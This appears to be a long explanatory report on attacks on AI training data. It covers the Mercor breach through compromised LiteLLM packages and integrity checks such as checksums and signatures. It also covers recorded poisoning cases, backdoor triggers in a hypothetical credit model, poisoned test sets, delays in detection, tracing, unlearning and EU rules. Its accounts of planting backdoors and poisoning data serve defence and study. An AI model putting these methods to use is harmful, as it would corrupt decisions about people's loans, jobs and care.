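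Some accounts, including The Next Web's, date the malicious versions of LiteLLM to 27 March, while LiteLLM itself gives 24 March. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* reports that the security firm Datadog also gives 24 March, and that it dates an attack on another package, Telnyx, to 27 March. The accounts that give the later date may have confused the two attacks.

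On 31 March, Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. By then another group, Lapsus$, which steals log-ins and extorts companies, was advertising Mercor's data. How the intruders got from LiteLLM to Mercor's files is less certain. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, wrote that they reportedly entered with a stolen credential for Tailscale, a private-network service. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, wrote that it was not clear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data, although researchers at the security firm Wiz thought the two groups had recently begun to work together.

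### What is confirmed, claimed and alleged

At first Mercor declined to say whether anyone had taken customers' or contractors' data. On 9 April Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe, a law firm looking for clients, complained in its *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026) that the company had not reported the attack to state attorneys general. Mercor later wrote to the people affected, in a letter that Massachusetts has published, that it had confirmed an intruder downloaded data from its systems and had reviewed the data to see whose personal information was included. The published copy has a gap where each recipient's letter would name the stolen items. Mercor offered two years of free credit monitoring to anyone who enrolled by 1 October 2026.

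The table separates this from what the thieves and the plaintiffs have said.

| | Mercor confirmed | Lapsus$ claimed | Lawsuits allege |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was taken | Personal information, itemised in individual letters | Source code, a user database, interview videos and identity documents | Interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers, among other data |
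| How much | Had not confirmed a figure in April | About 4 TB | Several terabytes |
| How many people | Notified individually | No number reported | More than 40,000 in one suit, "over 100" in another |

According to Hartman, Lapsus$ claimed to have 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database, and 3 TB of interview videos and identity documents such as passports. Lapsus$ had reason to exaggerate, because it was auctioning the data. It also published samples, which included internal messages and two videos that appeared to show Mercor's AI talking to contractors. The samples make it likely that Lapsus$ had some of the data, but they don't establish the total. The Next Web presents the 4 TB total as Mercor's own finding, whereas Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* states that Mercor had confirmed neither the size nor the authenticity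 of the leak.

The figure of 40,000 comes from a complaint that Lisa Gill filed on 1 April, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. She filed it one day after Mercor's first public confirmation, so her lawyers can hardly have known the result of its investigation. The plaintiffs in another early suit said the exact number was unclear but over 100, according to HR Dive. That number probably reflects a legal minimum rather than an estimate, since federal courts generally require at least 100 members for a class action of this type.

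Nolan equates a terabyte with about 1,000 hours of video, so the claimed 3 TB would hold about 3,000 hours. If each interview lasted 20 minutes, that would be 9,000 interviews, and fewer after allowing for the identity documents. Heavier compression would raise the number. The claim is therefore compatible with a breach that affected 40,000 people but exposed the faces of only some of them. But Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*, reported in November that Mercor draws on a network of more than 5 million experts, so the user database could cover far more than 40,000 people.

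### What applicants cannot replace

An applicant can change a stolen password in a minute and get a new passport in a few weeks, but she cannot get a new face or voice. Many banks identify new customers remotely by asking for a photograph of an identity document and a short live video, then checking that the two faces match. Someone with an applicant's passport scan and a recording of her talking has material for both parts of that check. Criminals were already trying such methods against ID.me's face checks in 2020, with much poorer tools.

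Ben Colman, the head of Reality Defender, wrote on LinkedIn that Mercor had handed criminals "the keys to creating deepfakes of countless people". His company sells software that detects deepfakes, so he has an interest in the warning, and he was predicting fraud, not reporting a case of it. The mechanism he describes is still plausible. The recordings will also lose their value slowly, because a person's face and voice change little in ten years and the tools for imitating them improve.

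Mercor offered two years of free credit monitoring, which doesn't match this loss very well. Credit monitoring alerts a person when someone opens an account in her name, but it would not catch a faked video call to her employer. If the files included interviews with applicants Mercor rejected, those applicants lost as much as the people it hired.

If the stolen source code includes the software that assesses interviews, a buyer could also study how the system scores answers and coach future job applicants to exploit it. The intrusion may also have made poisoning possible, since a stolen database password often allows the holder to change records as well as read them. Public accounts of the breach describe copying, and nobody appears to have reported altered records.

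### Customers and courts

Mercor's customers worried about losing their training methods. Several competing AI companies bought data from Mercor, so one intruder could have seen how each of them selects examples, instructs its markers and plans its training. These methods are harder for a rival to copy than a dataset. Nolan called the reports that customers' datasets and project details had leaked unconfirmed, and Mercor did not comment on them.

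Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. A spokesperson later confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects going. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had made no public comment by 4 April and that Google was thought to be assessing its exposure.

By 23 April Mercor faced at least seven class actions, several of which go beyond the theft. According to PYMNTS, plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, passed on background checks in breach of federal rules, and used recorded interviews to train AI models. If the last allegation is true, the stolen videos count as training data in the strict sense and not only as hiring records. Mercor said that it "strongly" disputed the "speculative claims"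 and that it complied with the law.

One suit also names LiteLLM and another Mercor supplier, Delve AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI talent recruiter Mercor hit with suit over March data breach* describes it as apparently only the second federal case under an Illinois law on AI analysis of video interviews. The law requires employers to explain the analysis, obtain consent and delete recordings. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* describes another suit, which the firm filed on 21 April on behalf of people who used the platform.

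Many of the contractors' claims may never reach a court. ClaimsHero's *Mercor data breach claim*, a page on which lawyers seek clients, says that Mercor's worker agreement sends disputes to private arbitration, so the lawyers are bringing many individual claims instead of a class action. Rejected applicants may have signed different terms. No judgment or settlement of the allegations appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

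Mercor kept growing after the breach. Its annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June, according to its co-chief executive Brendan Foody, up from $500 million the previous September. On 10 November the company announced $750 million in new funding at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of October 2025. Riley notes that this money includes purchases of employees' shares, so not all of it is new capital. Investors evidently did not expect the lawsuits to ruin the company, but their judgement has little bearing on how much the applicants lost.

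### Hugging Face and how to check for tampering

Someone who breaks into a site that hosts public datasets could steal data or alter what thousands of developers train on. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, deals with both dangers. The intruder reached "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials that the company's services use. Hugging Face was still assessing whether any partner or customer data was involved.

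Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users share on the site). It said it had verified that the packages and system images it publishes were clean. This is a stronger claim, because an investigator can find no evidence of a change without having proved that every file is the same as before. Hugging Face did not explain how it checked the datasets, but there are standard ways to do so.

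The simplest uses checksums. A checksum is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and with the common SHA-256 method it is 64 characters long. Changing one borrower's label from "repaid" to "defaulted" gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. A lender could use checksums as follows:

1. When a dataset is ready, calculate its checksum and record it with the date, the source of the data and the person responsible.
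2. Store that record where the people and programs that can edit the data cannot change it.
3. Calculate the checksum again before each training run and compare the two.
4. If they differ, compare the dataset with a backup to find the altered records.

For data that grow every month, each checksum can include the one before it:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, batchₖ)

H is the checksum method and batchₖ is the new month's records. An attacker who alters January's records changes January's checksum and therefore every later one. If an outside auditor holds a copy of December's checksum, the lender can detect a change in any month of the year by recalculating the chain.

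A checksum first calculated after a break-in can show only that the file hasn't changed since the calculation. LiteLLM faced this problem in March with its older releases. Its staff downloaded the published files for versions 1.78.0 to 1.82.6, calculated their checksums, searched them for traces of the known malware and compared them with the source code in its public repository. The comparison with the source code was the most informative check because it used a separate copy that the attackers had apparently not touched. Hugging Face also gives every version of a public dataset its own checksum-based identifier, so a developer who noted the identifier before July can download the same version and be fairly sure that it is unchanged.

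A digital signature adds evidence of who published a file. The publisher signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with a matching public key. A thief with only the publisher's PyPI password could upload a false version but not sign it. After the March attack, LiteLLM began signing its Docker images, the ready-to-run form of its software, and planned to replace its permanent passwords with short-lived ones. Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026) disclosed in *Contained* that attackers compromised the release system again in October and used it on the 21st to publish version 1.107.0, which contained software that steals credentials. Signing offers little protection if attackers control the system that holds the key, because that system can produce a valid signature for a malicious file.

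Access logs can show who opened or changed a dataset, even when no earlier checksum exists. Hugging Face used language models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion. It reconstructed the timeline and separated real damage from decoys in hours, rather than the days it would have expected. Logs are useful only if the intruder could not edit them, and it is hard to tell from them whether an employee or someone using the employee's stolen log-in was responsible.

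Fireworks AI, which runs openly available models for other companies, disclosed that intruders had stolen customers' datasets and model weights in October 2026, Inc. Russia reported. Uber, one of its customers, notified 149,346 people that someone had stolen personal information, including names, addresses, birth dates and driving-licence numbers. According to Dir.bg's *Хакери откраднаха личните данни и шофьорските книжки на близо 150 000 шофьори*, Uber had set up alerts for unauthorised access to its data at Fireworks, but none went off because the intruders used Fireworks' own valid credentials. It is not clear whether the drivers' records were training data.

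None of these methods can detect a record that was false when it arrived. If a clinic invents patients for a dosing study, the checksums on its files will still match. The NSA's guidance therefore recommends adding a provenance record, a signed and unalterable history of where data came from and how they changed. This record also helps defenders investigate. A hospital that knew which contributor supplied each patient's record in the warfarin data could refit the model 59 times, leaving out a different contributor each time, to see whether any of them had an unusual effect on the doses. An unusual effect might only reflect differences among patients, so the hospital would still have to check that contributor's records against the original charts.

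### Poisonings on record

Spammers' attempts to mistrain Gmail's spam filter are probably the clearest real case of data poisoning. When users mark a message as "spam" or "not spam", they supply a label that Google can use for training. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse of its services, wrote in 2018 that spammers regularly reported huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam". He counted at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Google described these as attempts and did not publish how much they changed the filter.

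Bursztein advised limiting how much of the training data any small group of users can supply, and comparing each new model with the old one before releasing it. Google was well placed to do this because it sees an enormous amount of mail and learns quickly when users start complaining about spam.

The second case concerns antivirus firms. In August 2015 Reuters reported that two unnamed former employees of Kaspersky Lab had accused the Russian company of sabotaging its rivals. Antivirus firms share suspicious files through services such as VirusTotal. The former employees said Kaspersky staff took legitimate files that many computers need, inserted malicious code and submitted the altered files anonymously. They said the aim was to make rivals' products classify the genuine files as dangerous too and disable them on customers' computers.

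Kaspersky denied the accusation and said it had been a victim of such an attack in 2012. Executives at Microsoft, AVG and Avast had earlier told Reuters that unknown parties had tried to cause such false alarms. So somebody probably did submit doctored files, but nobody has publicly proved who. It is also unclear how much of the damage came through trained models rather than ordinary lists of known malware. The case is still relevant to lending, where companies also rely on shared sources such as credit bureaus.

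Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the most famous example of poisoning, but also the least certain. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it posted racist and abusive messages. Peter Lee, then a research executive at Microsoft, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people". However, many of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, which is closer to evasion than to poisoning. Microsoft did not publish enough detail to show how much Tay had learned from the abuse and how much it had only repeated.

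Poison Fountain is a public campaign to poison language models. In January 2026 The Register, a technology news site, reported that the campaign's anonymous organisers were asking website owners to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers to pages of computer code with subtle mistakes. The organisers regard AI as a threat to humanity and were encouraged by the finding that a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor. But their faulty code has no trigger, so, as with false medical claims, the campaign would probably need to supply a substantial share of the examples on a given programming task. Nobody seems to have publicly measured whether it has affected any model, and because the campaign is public, developers have a chance to filter out the pages.

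### No known case in credit, hiring, medicine or justice

None of these cases involved a model that decides about someone's loan, job, treatment or bail, and no confirmed poisoning of such a model appears to be public. That conclusion is based on well-known cases, and a systematic search of the incident databases would provide stronger evidence.

The databases would have their own gaps. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news articles into AI incidents and summarises them with AI. The monitor has two entries on the Mercor breach, *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* and *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships*. The second also covers an unrelated leak of source code at Anthropic, so the number of entries is a poor guide to the number of events. The tags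 on the two entries cover such things as the industry, the people affected and the kind of harm, and would not distinguish a poisoned hiring model from a badly built one. More importantly, the monitor would miss any poisoning that no journalist heard about.

Such attacks are probably rare. A thief can sell stolen records or demand a ransom at once, as Lapsus$ did, while someone who poisons a credit model must wait for the next retraining and may gain nothing. For a fraudster who wants a loan, using a stolen identity is simpler than corrupting a bank's data. Spammers had unusually favourable conditions at Gmail, where anybody could supply labels for free and profit within days, whereas borrowers cannot label their own records.

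Poor detection is an equally good explanation for some kinds of attack. Suppose a share d of poisonings become public. If n have happened, the probability that none is known is

(1 − d)ⁿ

Indiscriminate poisoning makes a model visibly worse. If half of such attacks became public, the chance that ten of them would all stay hidden would be about one in a thousand, so the lack of public reports is fair evidence that this kind of attack on important models is uncommon. Targeted poisoning is much harder to notice. If only one such attack in fifty became public, the chance that ten would all stay hidden would be 82%. Both disclosure rates are guesses, but the lack of reports is weaker evidence about targeted attacks as long as they are much harder to notice than indiscriminate ones.

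A company that discovers false records may also keep quiet. US notification laws mainly concern personal information that an outsider has obtained, so they may not apply to a lender that deletes 40 invented borrowers and refits its model. The Gmail attempts are public because Google chose to describe them, but banks and hospitals gain little from disclosing theirs.

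## Why the harm often appears only after the decision

Data poisoning can take a long time to notice because the outcomes that would call a decision into question, such as blood test results, repayments and rearrests, come weeks, months or years later, and some never come.

### Waiting for the outcome

Clinic staff catch a wrong warfarin dose in the first weeks, when they check the patient's INR and adjust the dose. This protects the patient, but a nurse who changes one prescription by 11 mg a week has no reason to suspect the training data, because even a model trained on clean data is typically off by about 8.5 mg a week. The fault becomes apparent only when someone compares the recommended and final doses of many patients.

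Loans take longer to label. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, studied Monedo, an online company that made small loans in Spain. It counted a loan as bad when the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row, so no loan could be labelled bad in its first three months. Zhao and Cochran waited a full year before labelling an account. If the invented lender did the same and installed a poisoned model on 1 January, its first labels would arrive the following January, and it would need two years to label every loan from the model's first year. A lender that retrains each quarter would have replaced the model four times by the time the first label arrived. For the COMPAS records, the wait is two years per defendant.

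### People whose outcome nobody sees

Selective labels are a worse problem than delay. Labels are selective when an outcome is visible only for people who received a particular decision. The standard example, from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), is bail. A court learns whether a defendant will come back for his hearing only if the judge releases him. A defendant in jail cannot miss a hearing, so the records never contain evidence that detaining him was a mistake. Similarly, an employer never sees the work of an applicant it rejected, and a lender never learns whether a borrower it refused would have repaid.

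When false records lead a lender to approve bad borrowers, the loans default and somebody asks why, but refusing good borrowers produces no defaults to investigate. The attack on the invented lender made it refuse loans to 40 good borrowers in group B. The share of its loans that would default rose only from 7.1% (350 of 4,900) to 7.2% (350 of 4,860).

The refusals also reduce the number of genuine repayment records in the next training set. Out of every 1,000 applicants from group B, the lender used to gain records of 350 people who repaid, and now it gains 310. The false defaults stay in the data, with fewer genuine repayments to offset them.

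To measure how much a lender misses, Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random. Of those loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans it had approved in the usual way. These rates don't fit the data set's mix of about two accepted applications for each rejected one, because more than 100% of the rejected applicants would have had to default. The data set probably leaves out many rejections, since Monedo usually accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. At a 30% acceptance rate, about 78% of rejected applicants would have defaulted, which is believable.

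Kozodoi and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew every applicant's true outcome. Even with no attacker, a test on accepted borrowers predicted that 1.4% of new loans would go bad, but 21% did. A lender whose ordinary tests are that inaccurate would hardly notice an extra percentage point or two of bad loans caused by false records.

Kozodoi and colleagues include the refused applicants in the test and guess their outcomes many times over, using a prior estimate of each one's risk. On the Monedo data, this cut the typical error in the predicted share of bad loans from 3.6 to 1.3 percentage points. But the prior can come from the scoring model already in use, in which case poisoning that model also corrupts the guesses. The method still beat a test on accepted borrowers when the prior was badly distorted, but they distorted it with random flips and general shifts and did not test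 an error aimed at one group.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed contraction, a method for testing bail models that uses differences between judges' release rates. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and another releases 70, and both get similar cases. The researcher removes the 20 defendants the model rates riskiest from the lenient judge's 90. The outcomes of the remaining 70 are on record, so she can compare them with those of the strict judge's 70. The method cannot test the model on the ten people whom even the lenient judge detained. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, still treats selective labels as the core obstacle to testing such systems, and welcomes newer statistical methods that other researchers have tried on real criminal-justice data.

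### A small group inside a good average

Approval rates need no outcome, so the lender can watch them from the first day. The difficulty there is chance. A standard approximation gives the number of applicants needed to detect a change in a rate:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here d is the size of the change, p is the average of the two rates, and n is the number of applicants needed in each period. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a real change. For a fall in group B's approvals from 40% to 36%,

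n ≈ 16 × 0.38 × 0.62 / 0.04² ≈ 2,360

To detect the change, the lender needs records of 2,360 group B applicants under the old model, which it has on file, and another 2,360 under the new one. At 200 applicants a month, collecting the second set takes about a year. By then the lender has refused about 94 people whom the clean model would have approved, and it still has a one-in-five chance of missing the change.

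A manager who watches only the overall approval rate would wait far longer. That rate fell from 49.0% to 48.6%, and the lender would need about 250,000 applicants in each period to detect so small a change. At 2,000 applicants a month, that is more than ten years.

Smaller attacks can do more harm before anyone detects them. If group B's approval rate fell by only 2 percentage points, the lender would need about 9,500 applicants to detect the drop, which would take four years. In that time, the attack would cause it to refuse about 190 people. Halving the drop quadruples the time needed to detect it, so the number of people harmed doubles.

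### Poisoned tests, silent triggers and theft

Test data from the same source as the training data can mislead a lender that is choosing between models, as well as an auditor. Suppose the lender's table holds 10,000 honest records and 500 false ones, and it sets aside a random fifth for testing. The test set then contains 2,000 honest records and about 100 false ones. On the honest records the clean model is right 77.0% of the time and the poisoned model 76.6%. The attacker designed the false records to contradict the clean model, so say it gets 30 of them right and the poisoned model gets 80. The scores are

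- clean model: (1,540 + 30) / 2,100 = 74.8%
- poisoned model: (1,532 + 80) / 2,100 = 76.8%

The lender would install the poisoned model because it did better.

A backdoor does not affect a model's decisions until someone submits the trigger. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, name this as the main reason that defences against poisoning struggle, since they must find a fault that has not yet caused any symptoms. In lending, even the first use would attract little attention. An accomplice who submitted the trigger would get his loan, and his default months later would be one of the 350 that the lender expects for every 4,900 loans.

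Stealing training data does not change a system's decisions, so monitoring those decisions will not reveal the theft. The harm comes later and elsewhere. A criminal may use a job applicant's stolen passport scan and interview video to commit fraud at a bank years later, and she would have no easy way to connect it with the company where she once applied. Mercor could at least establish that an intruder had downloaded files and write to the people in them. If a hospital's model reveals who was a patient at its HIV clinic, the hospital has no stolen file to report, because the attacker only sent queries to the model.

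### Projected delays in health care

Nobody has measured how long real poisonings of medical models go unnoticed, because no confirmed case is public. The most detailed estimates come from *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, January 2026), which reviewed 41 security studies and estimated how long it would take to discover each of eight hypothetical attacks on health-care systems.

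| Invented attack | Projected delay | Authors' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-room scheduler trained on fake feedback | 3–6 months | Medium |
| X-ray model that misses pneumonia in one group | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Language model that favours certain drugs | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Cancer model that several hospitals train together | Over a year | Medium |
| Medical base model poisoned at its vendor | Over a year | Medium |
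| Intensive-care triage in a crisis | Over a year | Low |
| Hundreds of actors paid to pose as patients | Over a year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation | 3–5 years | Low |

Abtahi and colleagues state that their scenarios are "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents" and that the delays are based on expert judgement, so the figures are not measured averages. The abstract gives 6 to 12 months as the common range, but the main text describes backdoored systems running unnoticed for 6 to 24 months.

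The reasons behind the estimates are easier to assess. Surgeons in the United States perform about 40,000 transplants a year, the results take years to appear, and no hospital could test a suspicion by deliberately giving organs to the wrong people. The formula for approval rates gives a rough check on the estimates. If one-year survival fell from 90% to 88% in a group that receives a tenth of the transplants, detecting the drop in a national register would require data on about 3,900 patients from that group. That would take a year of transplants and another year of follow-up if someone was monitoring the group. If nobody was, three to five years to detection seems reasonable.

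Abtahi and colleagues also cite a real case of slow harm without an attacker. For decades, doctors used a kidney function formula that included the patient's race, which delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation until its removal in 2022. Because the formula was public throughout, the case is better evidence of how long a known distortion can last in medicine than of how long a hidden one would.

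The claim that a few hundred false records are enough to poison a model, whatever the size of its data set, is based mostly on evidence from backdoor attacks and may not hold for attacks without a trigger.

### Finding it sooner

The easiest improvement is to run the old model beside the new one. Each month the new model would refuse about eight people in group B whom the old one would have approved. If it never did the reverse, eight changes in the same direction would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so one month could be enough to detect the problem. But retraining on clean data changes decisions in both directions too. If 18 people in group B lost approval each month and 10 gained it, the lender would need three or four months, which is still far better than a year.

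A lender that has kept its past applications can compare the new model with the old one before releasing it. On last year's 2,400 applicants from group B, the two models would disagree on about 96 loans. The lender must pay to keep the old software and its data feeds working, and to have someone decide which model is right. The method fails if the false records arrived before the old model was trained.

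Abtahi and colleagues propose something similar for hospitals, comparing the current model with its two predecessors and with other vendors' models. They have not tested it or worked out what it would cost. Expert radiologists disagree about roughly 3–5% of cases, and if the models disagreed as often, a hospital that reads 1,000 scans a day would have 30 to 50 harmless disagreements to review daily. They suggest looking for a sudden rise in disagreement about one group of patients and ignoring single cases.

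Trusted test data address the problem of test data coming from the same source as the training data. Staff pick several hundred past borrowers at random, check each file against the bank's ledger, and store the list where nobody who handles the training data can edit it. Integrity checks can later confirm that the list hasn't been changed. This takes labour, and the list goes out of date as the economy and the applicants change. The list is also small, so a fall of 4 points among 100 files from group B represents only four people.

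Random approvals supply the labels that selective labelling removes, but they are expensive. Suppose the invented lender approves 5% of the people its model refuses, chosen at random. That makes about 51 loans a month, of which about 32 would default. Each default would also damage the borrower's credit record. The method is too slow to detect this attack, because only six of the 51 loans would go to group B. The lender would need about 1,450 random loans to group B after the change, or 20 years' worth, to notice that the share of good borrowers among the group's refused applicants had risen from 25% to 30%. Random approvals are more useful for keeping later test and training sets from consisting only of people the model would have approved. A lender can cut the cost by approving only applicants just below the cut-off, though it then learns nothing about those further down.

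Monitoring by group requires knowing each applicant's group, but many US lenders don't record race or sex for loans other than mortgages and would have to estimate them. Monitoring also produces false alarms. Checking 20 groups every month means 240 tests a year, and at the usual 5% level about 12 would raise an alarm by chance. A threshold strict enough to prevent this would multiply the number of applicants needed by about 2.6, so the wait for group B would grow from one year to about two and a half.

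Stored versions of the data make nearly all of this possible. Storage is cheap, but every copy is one more thing to steal. A lender that keeps five years of applications as a defence against poisoning could lose five years of applicants' details in one break-in.

### Tracing the false records

Once the lender suspects poisoning, it has to find the records responsible. Shan and colleagues built a tool that works backwards from one wrong decision:

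1. Give the tool the wrong decision, the model and the whole training set.
2. Sort the training records into clusters according to their effect on the model's weights.
3. Approximately remove one cluster's influence and check whether the model still makes the wrong decision. If it does, set that cluster aside as innocent.
4. Sort the remaining records again, and repeat until only the suspects are left.

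They tested the method on image and malware classifiers with six kinds of poisoning. In every case, at least 98.4% of the records it flagged were false, and it found at least 96.8% of the false ones. At those rates, it would find about 484 of the invented lender's 500 false records and wrongly flag about eight genuine ones. Influence functions, an older technique, estimate how much each training record contributed to a decision. On one of the image tasks they found less than 69% of the false records, and on a larger data set they had not finished after 15 days. Influence functions work much better on linear models such as logistic regression, so a traditional credit-scoring model would be easier to investigate than a neural network.

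The tool has to start from a decision known to be wrong. Selective labels make such decisions hard to find, because a refused borrower who would have repaid looks the same in the lender's files as one who would not. The most likely starting point is a complaint or a disagreement between the old model and the new one. The tool identifies only records, so the lender also needs provenance logs to learn which vendor, branch or employee supplied them.

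When several banks train a model together, each bank keeps its own records, so investigators have to trace the participants instead. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe their method in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* as the first for doing this. Such tracing usually depends on saved copies of the updates that each participant sent during training, according to *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026). With 20 banks, 500 rounds of training and four bytes per weight, the copies would take about 40 GB for a model with a million weights and about 280 TB for a language model with 7 billion. The same review notes that when a model answers from retrieved documents, investigators can trace a wrong answer to the poisoned document. A hospital could therefore find a planted passage in its reference library much more easily than a false article in a model's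 pretraining text.

### Removing their effect

Repairing a credit scorer or a dosing formula means deleting the false records and refitting the model, which takes minutes. Retraining a large language model can take months and a great deal of money, so researchers have looked for ways to remove the influence of chosen records from a finished model, which they call machine unlearning.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight such methods under favourable conditions in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. Each received the full list of poisoned records and up to a tenth of the computing used in the original training. None consistently matched retraining. The table shows some results for an image classifier with ten categories, after an indiscriminate attack on 1,250 of its 50,000 training pictures.

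| Repair | Accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| More training on the clean pictures | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a copy to keep what the model learned from clean pictures and drop the rest | 84.2% |
| More training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Training in reverse on the poisoned pictures | 10.0% |
| Retraining the whole model without the poison | 89.2% |

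Against indiscriminate poisoning, further training on clean data recovered most of the lost accuracy. So did SCRUB, although Pawelczyk and colleagues write that it completely failed. Their conclusion is stronger for targeted attacks, where further training on clean data usually left the planted errors in place. A lender would also have the most trouble noticing these attacks.

They suggest two reasons, which they checked on simple linear models. First, poisoned records move a model's weights much further than the same number of ordinary records do, so undoing the change takes more training than the methods allow. Second, they move the weights in a direction that clean records hardly affect. In the lending example, the trigger was a rare job title combined with an income ending in 37. Almost no honest applicant has both, so more training on honest applicants does little to change what the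 model learned about the trigger.

Standard checks can also miss a failure to remove data from a model. Most of the unlearning methods Pawelczyk and colleagues studied looked successful on an ordinary membership-inference test, but much worse when the researchers added random noise to some records and measured how much of it the model still reflected. A hospital that relied on the ordinary test could wrongly tell a patient that her record no longer affected its model.

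Retraining works only if the owner has found nearly all the false records. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel and colleagues, 2024) reports that when 1% of the training data had been manipulated, retraining failed even though the researchers had identified 80% of the manipulated records. If an attacker plants 1,500 tampered documents when 250 are enough to create a backdoor, a developer who finds 80% of them leaves 300 in the data, which is enough for the backdoor to survive.

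Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, found that the damage from false records left behind after a cleanup depends on how much the records have in common. If an attacker flipped labels at random, each remaining record does only local damage, but if the records all share a trigger, a few are enough for the model to learn it again. Their method adds spare capacity to the finished model and removes what the model learned from the known false records. It then trains the model further on all the data while steering the false pattern into the spare capacity, and finally deletes that capacity.

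The model classified 35% of 1,000 corrupted pictures correctly with no repair, 54% after retraining without the known ones, and 81% after REM. These figures are averages over cases in which the owner had found between 10% and 100% of the corrupted pictures. REM and retraining gave the same accuracy on ordinary pictures. This is the most encouraging reply to Pawelczyk and colleagues, but the tests covered only small image classifiers, not tables or text.

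Other recent work is divided. *MUBox* (2025) assumed that the owner had found all the poisoned records, yet results still varied widely with the type and size of the attack. One method worked against 2,500 flipped labels but not 5,000. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) repaired models that summarise text by training in reverse on about 1,000 detected records. This took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor and hardly affected the quality of other summaries. Reverse training had reduced the image classifier to guessing, but it probably worked here because the researchers took very small steps and stopped whenever performance on clean text fell. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that most existing methods deteriorate quickly when the owner has found less than 80% of the false records. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the word "unlearning",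 still treats poisoning as a test that these methods often fail. Until someone repeats the tests on the kind of model in question, an owner who can afford to retrain should do so.

### Reopening past decisions

Repairing the model corrects future decisions but does not help the 94 people already refused. To find them, the lender can fit the model twice to the same data, once with the false records and once without, and run both versions on every stored application from the poisoned period. The affected applicants are those whose result changes. Comparing last year's model with today's would be less exact, because the two also differ for reasons unrelated to the poisoning. The lender only needs to find out whom the clean model would have approved, not who would have repaid.

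Working out which past decisions the poisoning changed requires each application exactly as the model scored it, the model version, the cut-off and any change that a human reviewer made. Few of these can be rebuilt later if nobody saved them. Stored versions of the training data show when the first false record arrived, and so how far back to look. Tracing false records is imperfect, and a few that remain in the "clean" version could leave some borderline applicants on the wrong side of the cut-off.

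The remedy available then depends on the decision. A lender can invite a refused borrower to apply again, but the house she wanted may have been sold. An employer has usually filled the job. A court can review the case of someone still in jail but cannot give back the months already served. Warfarin clinics will have corrected most of the doses long ago, so they would reopen their files to find patients who bled or had a clot in the first weeks and to tell them why. Some people will have gained from the false records, and a lender can rarely call in an honest borrower's loan over its own model's mistake.

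Most of the people affected will not come forward, because their refusal letters gave them no reason to think anything went wrong, so the lender has to write to them again.

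## What the law requires before and after a bad decision

The hypothetical lender can identify the applicants its poisoned model refused, but few laws would require it to notify them. AI rules mostly cover what happens before a decision, and older data-breach rules protect the people in the training data, not the people affected by the model's decisions. Several of the newest rules do not apply yet.

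| Rule | What it covers | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Injury and damage from defective products, including software | Products sold after 9 December 2026 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Consequential decisions in seven domains | 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold |
| EU AI Act, Annex III | Credit, hiring, life and health insurance, public benefits, policing and courts | 2 December 2027 |
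| EU AI Act, Annex I | AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, older systems | High-risk systems that public authorities already use | 2 August 2030 |

The AI Act's duties for credit and hiring systems were due to begin in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

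### Before the decision

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name. A bank that builds its own credit model is both the provider and the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system.

Article 10 requires the provider to manage the origin, labelling and cleaning of the training data and to check them for biases likely to lead to discrimination. The data must be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 15(5) mentions data poisoning by name and requires the provider, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data or pre-trained components, evasion, and attacks on confidentiality.

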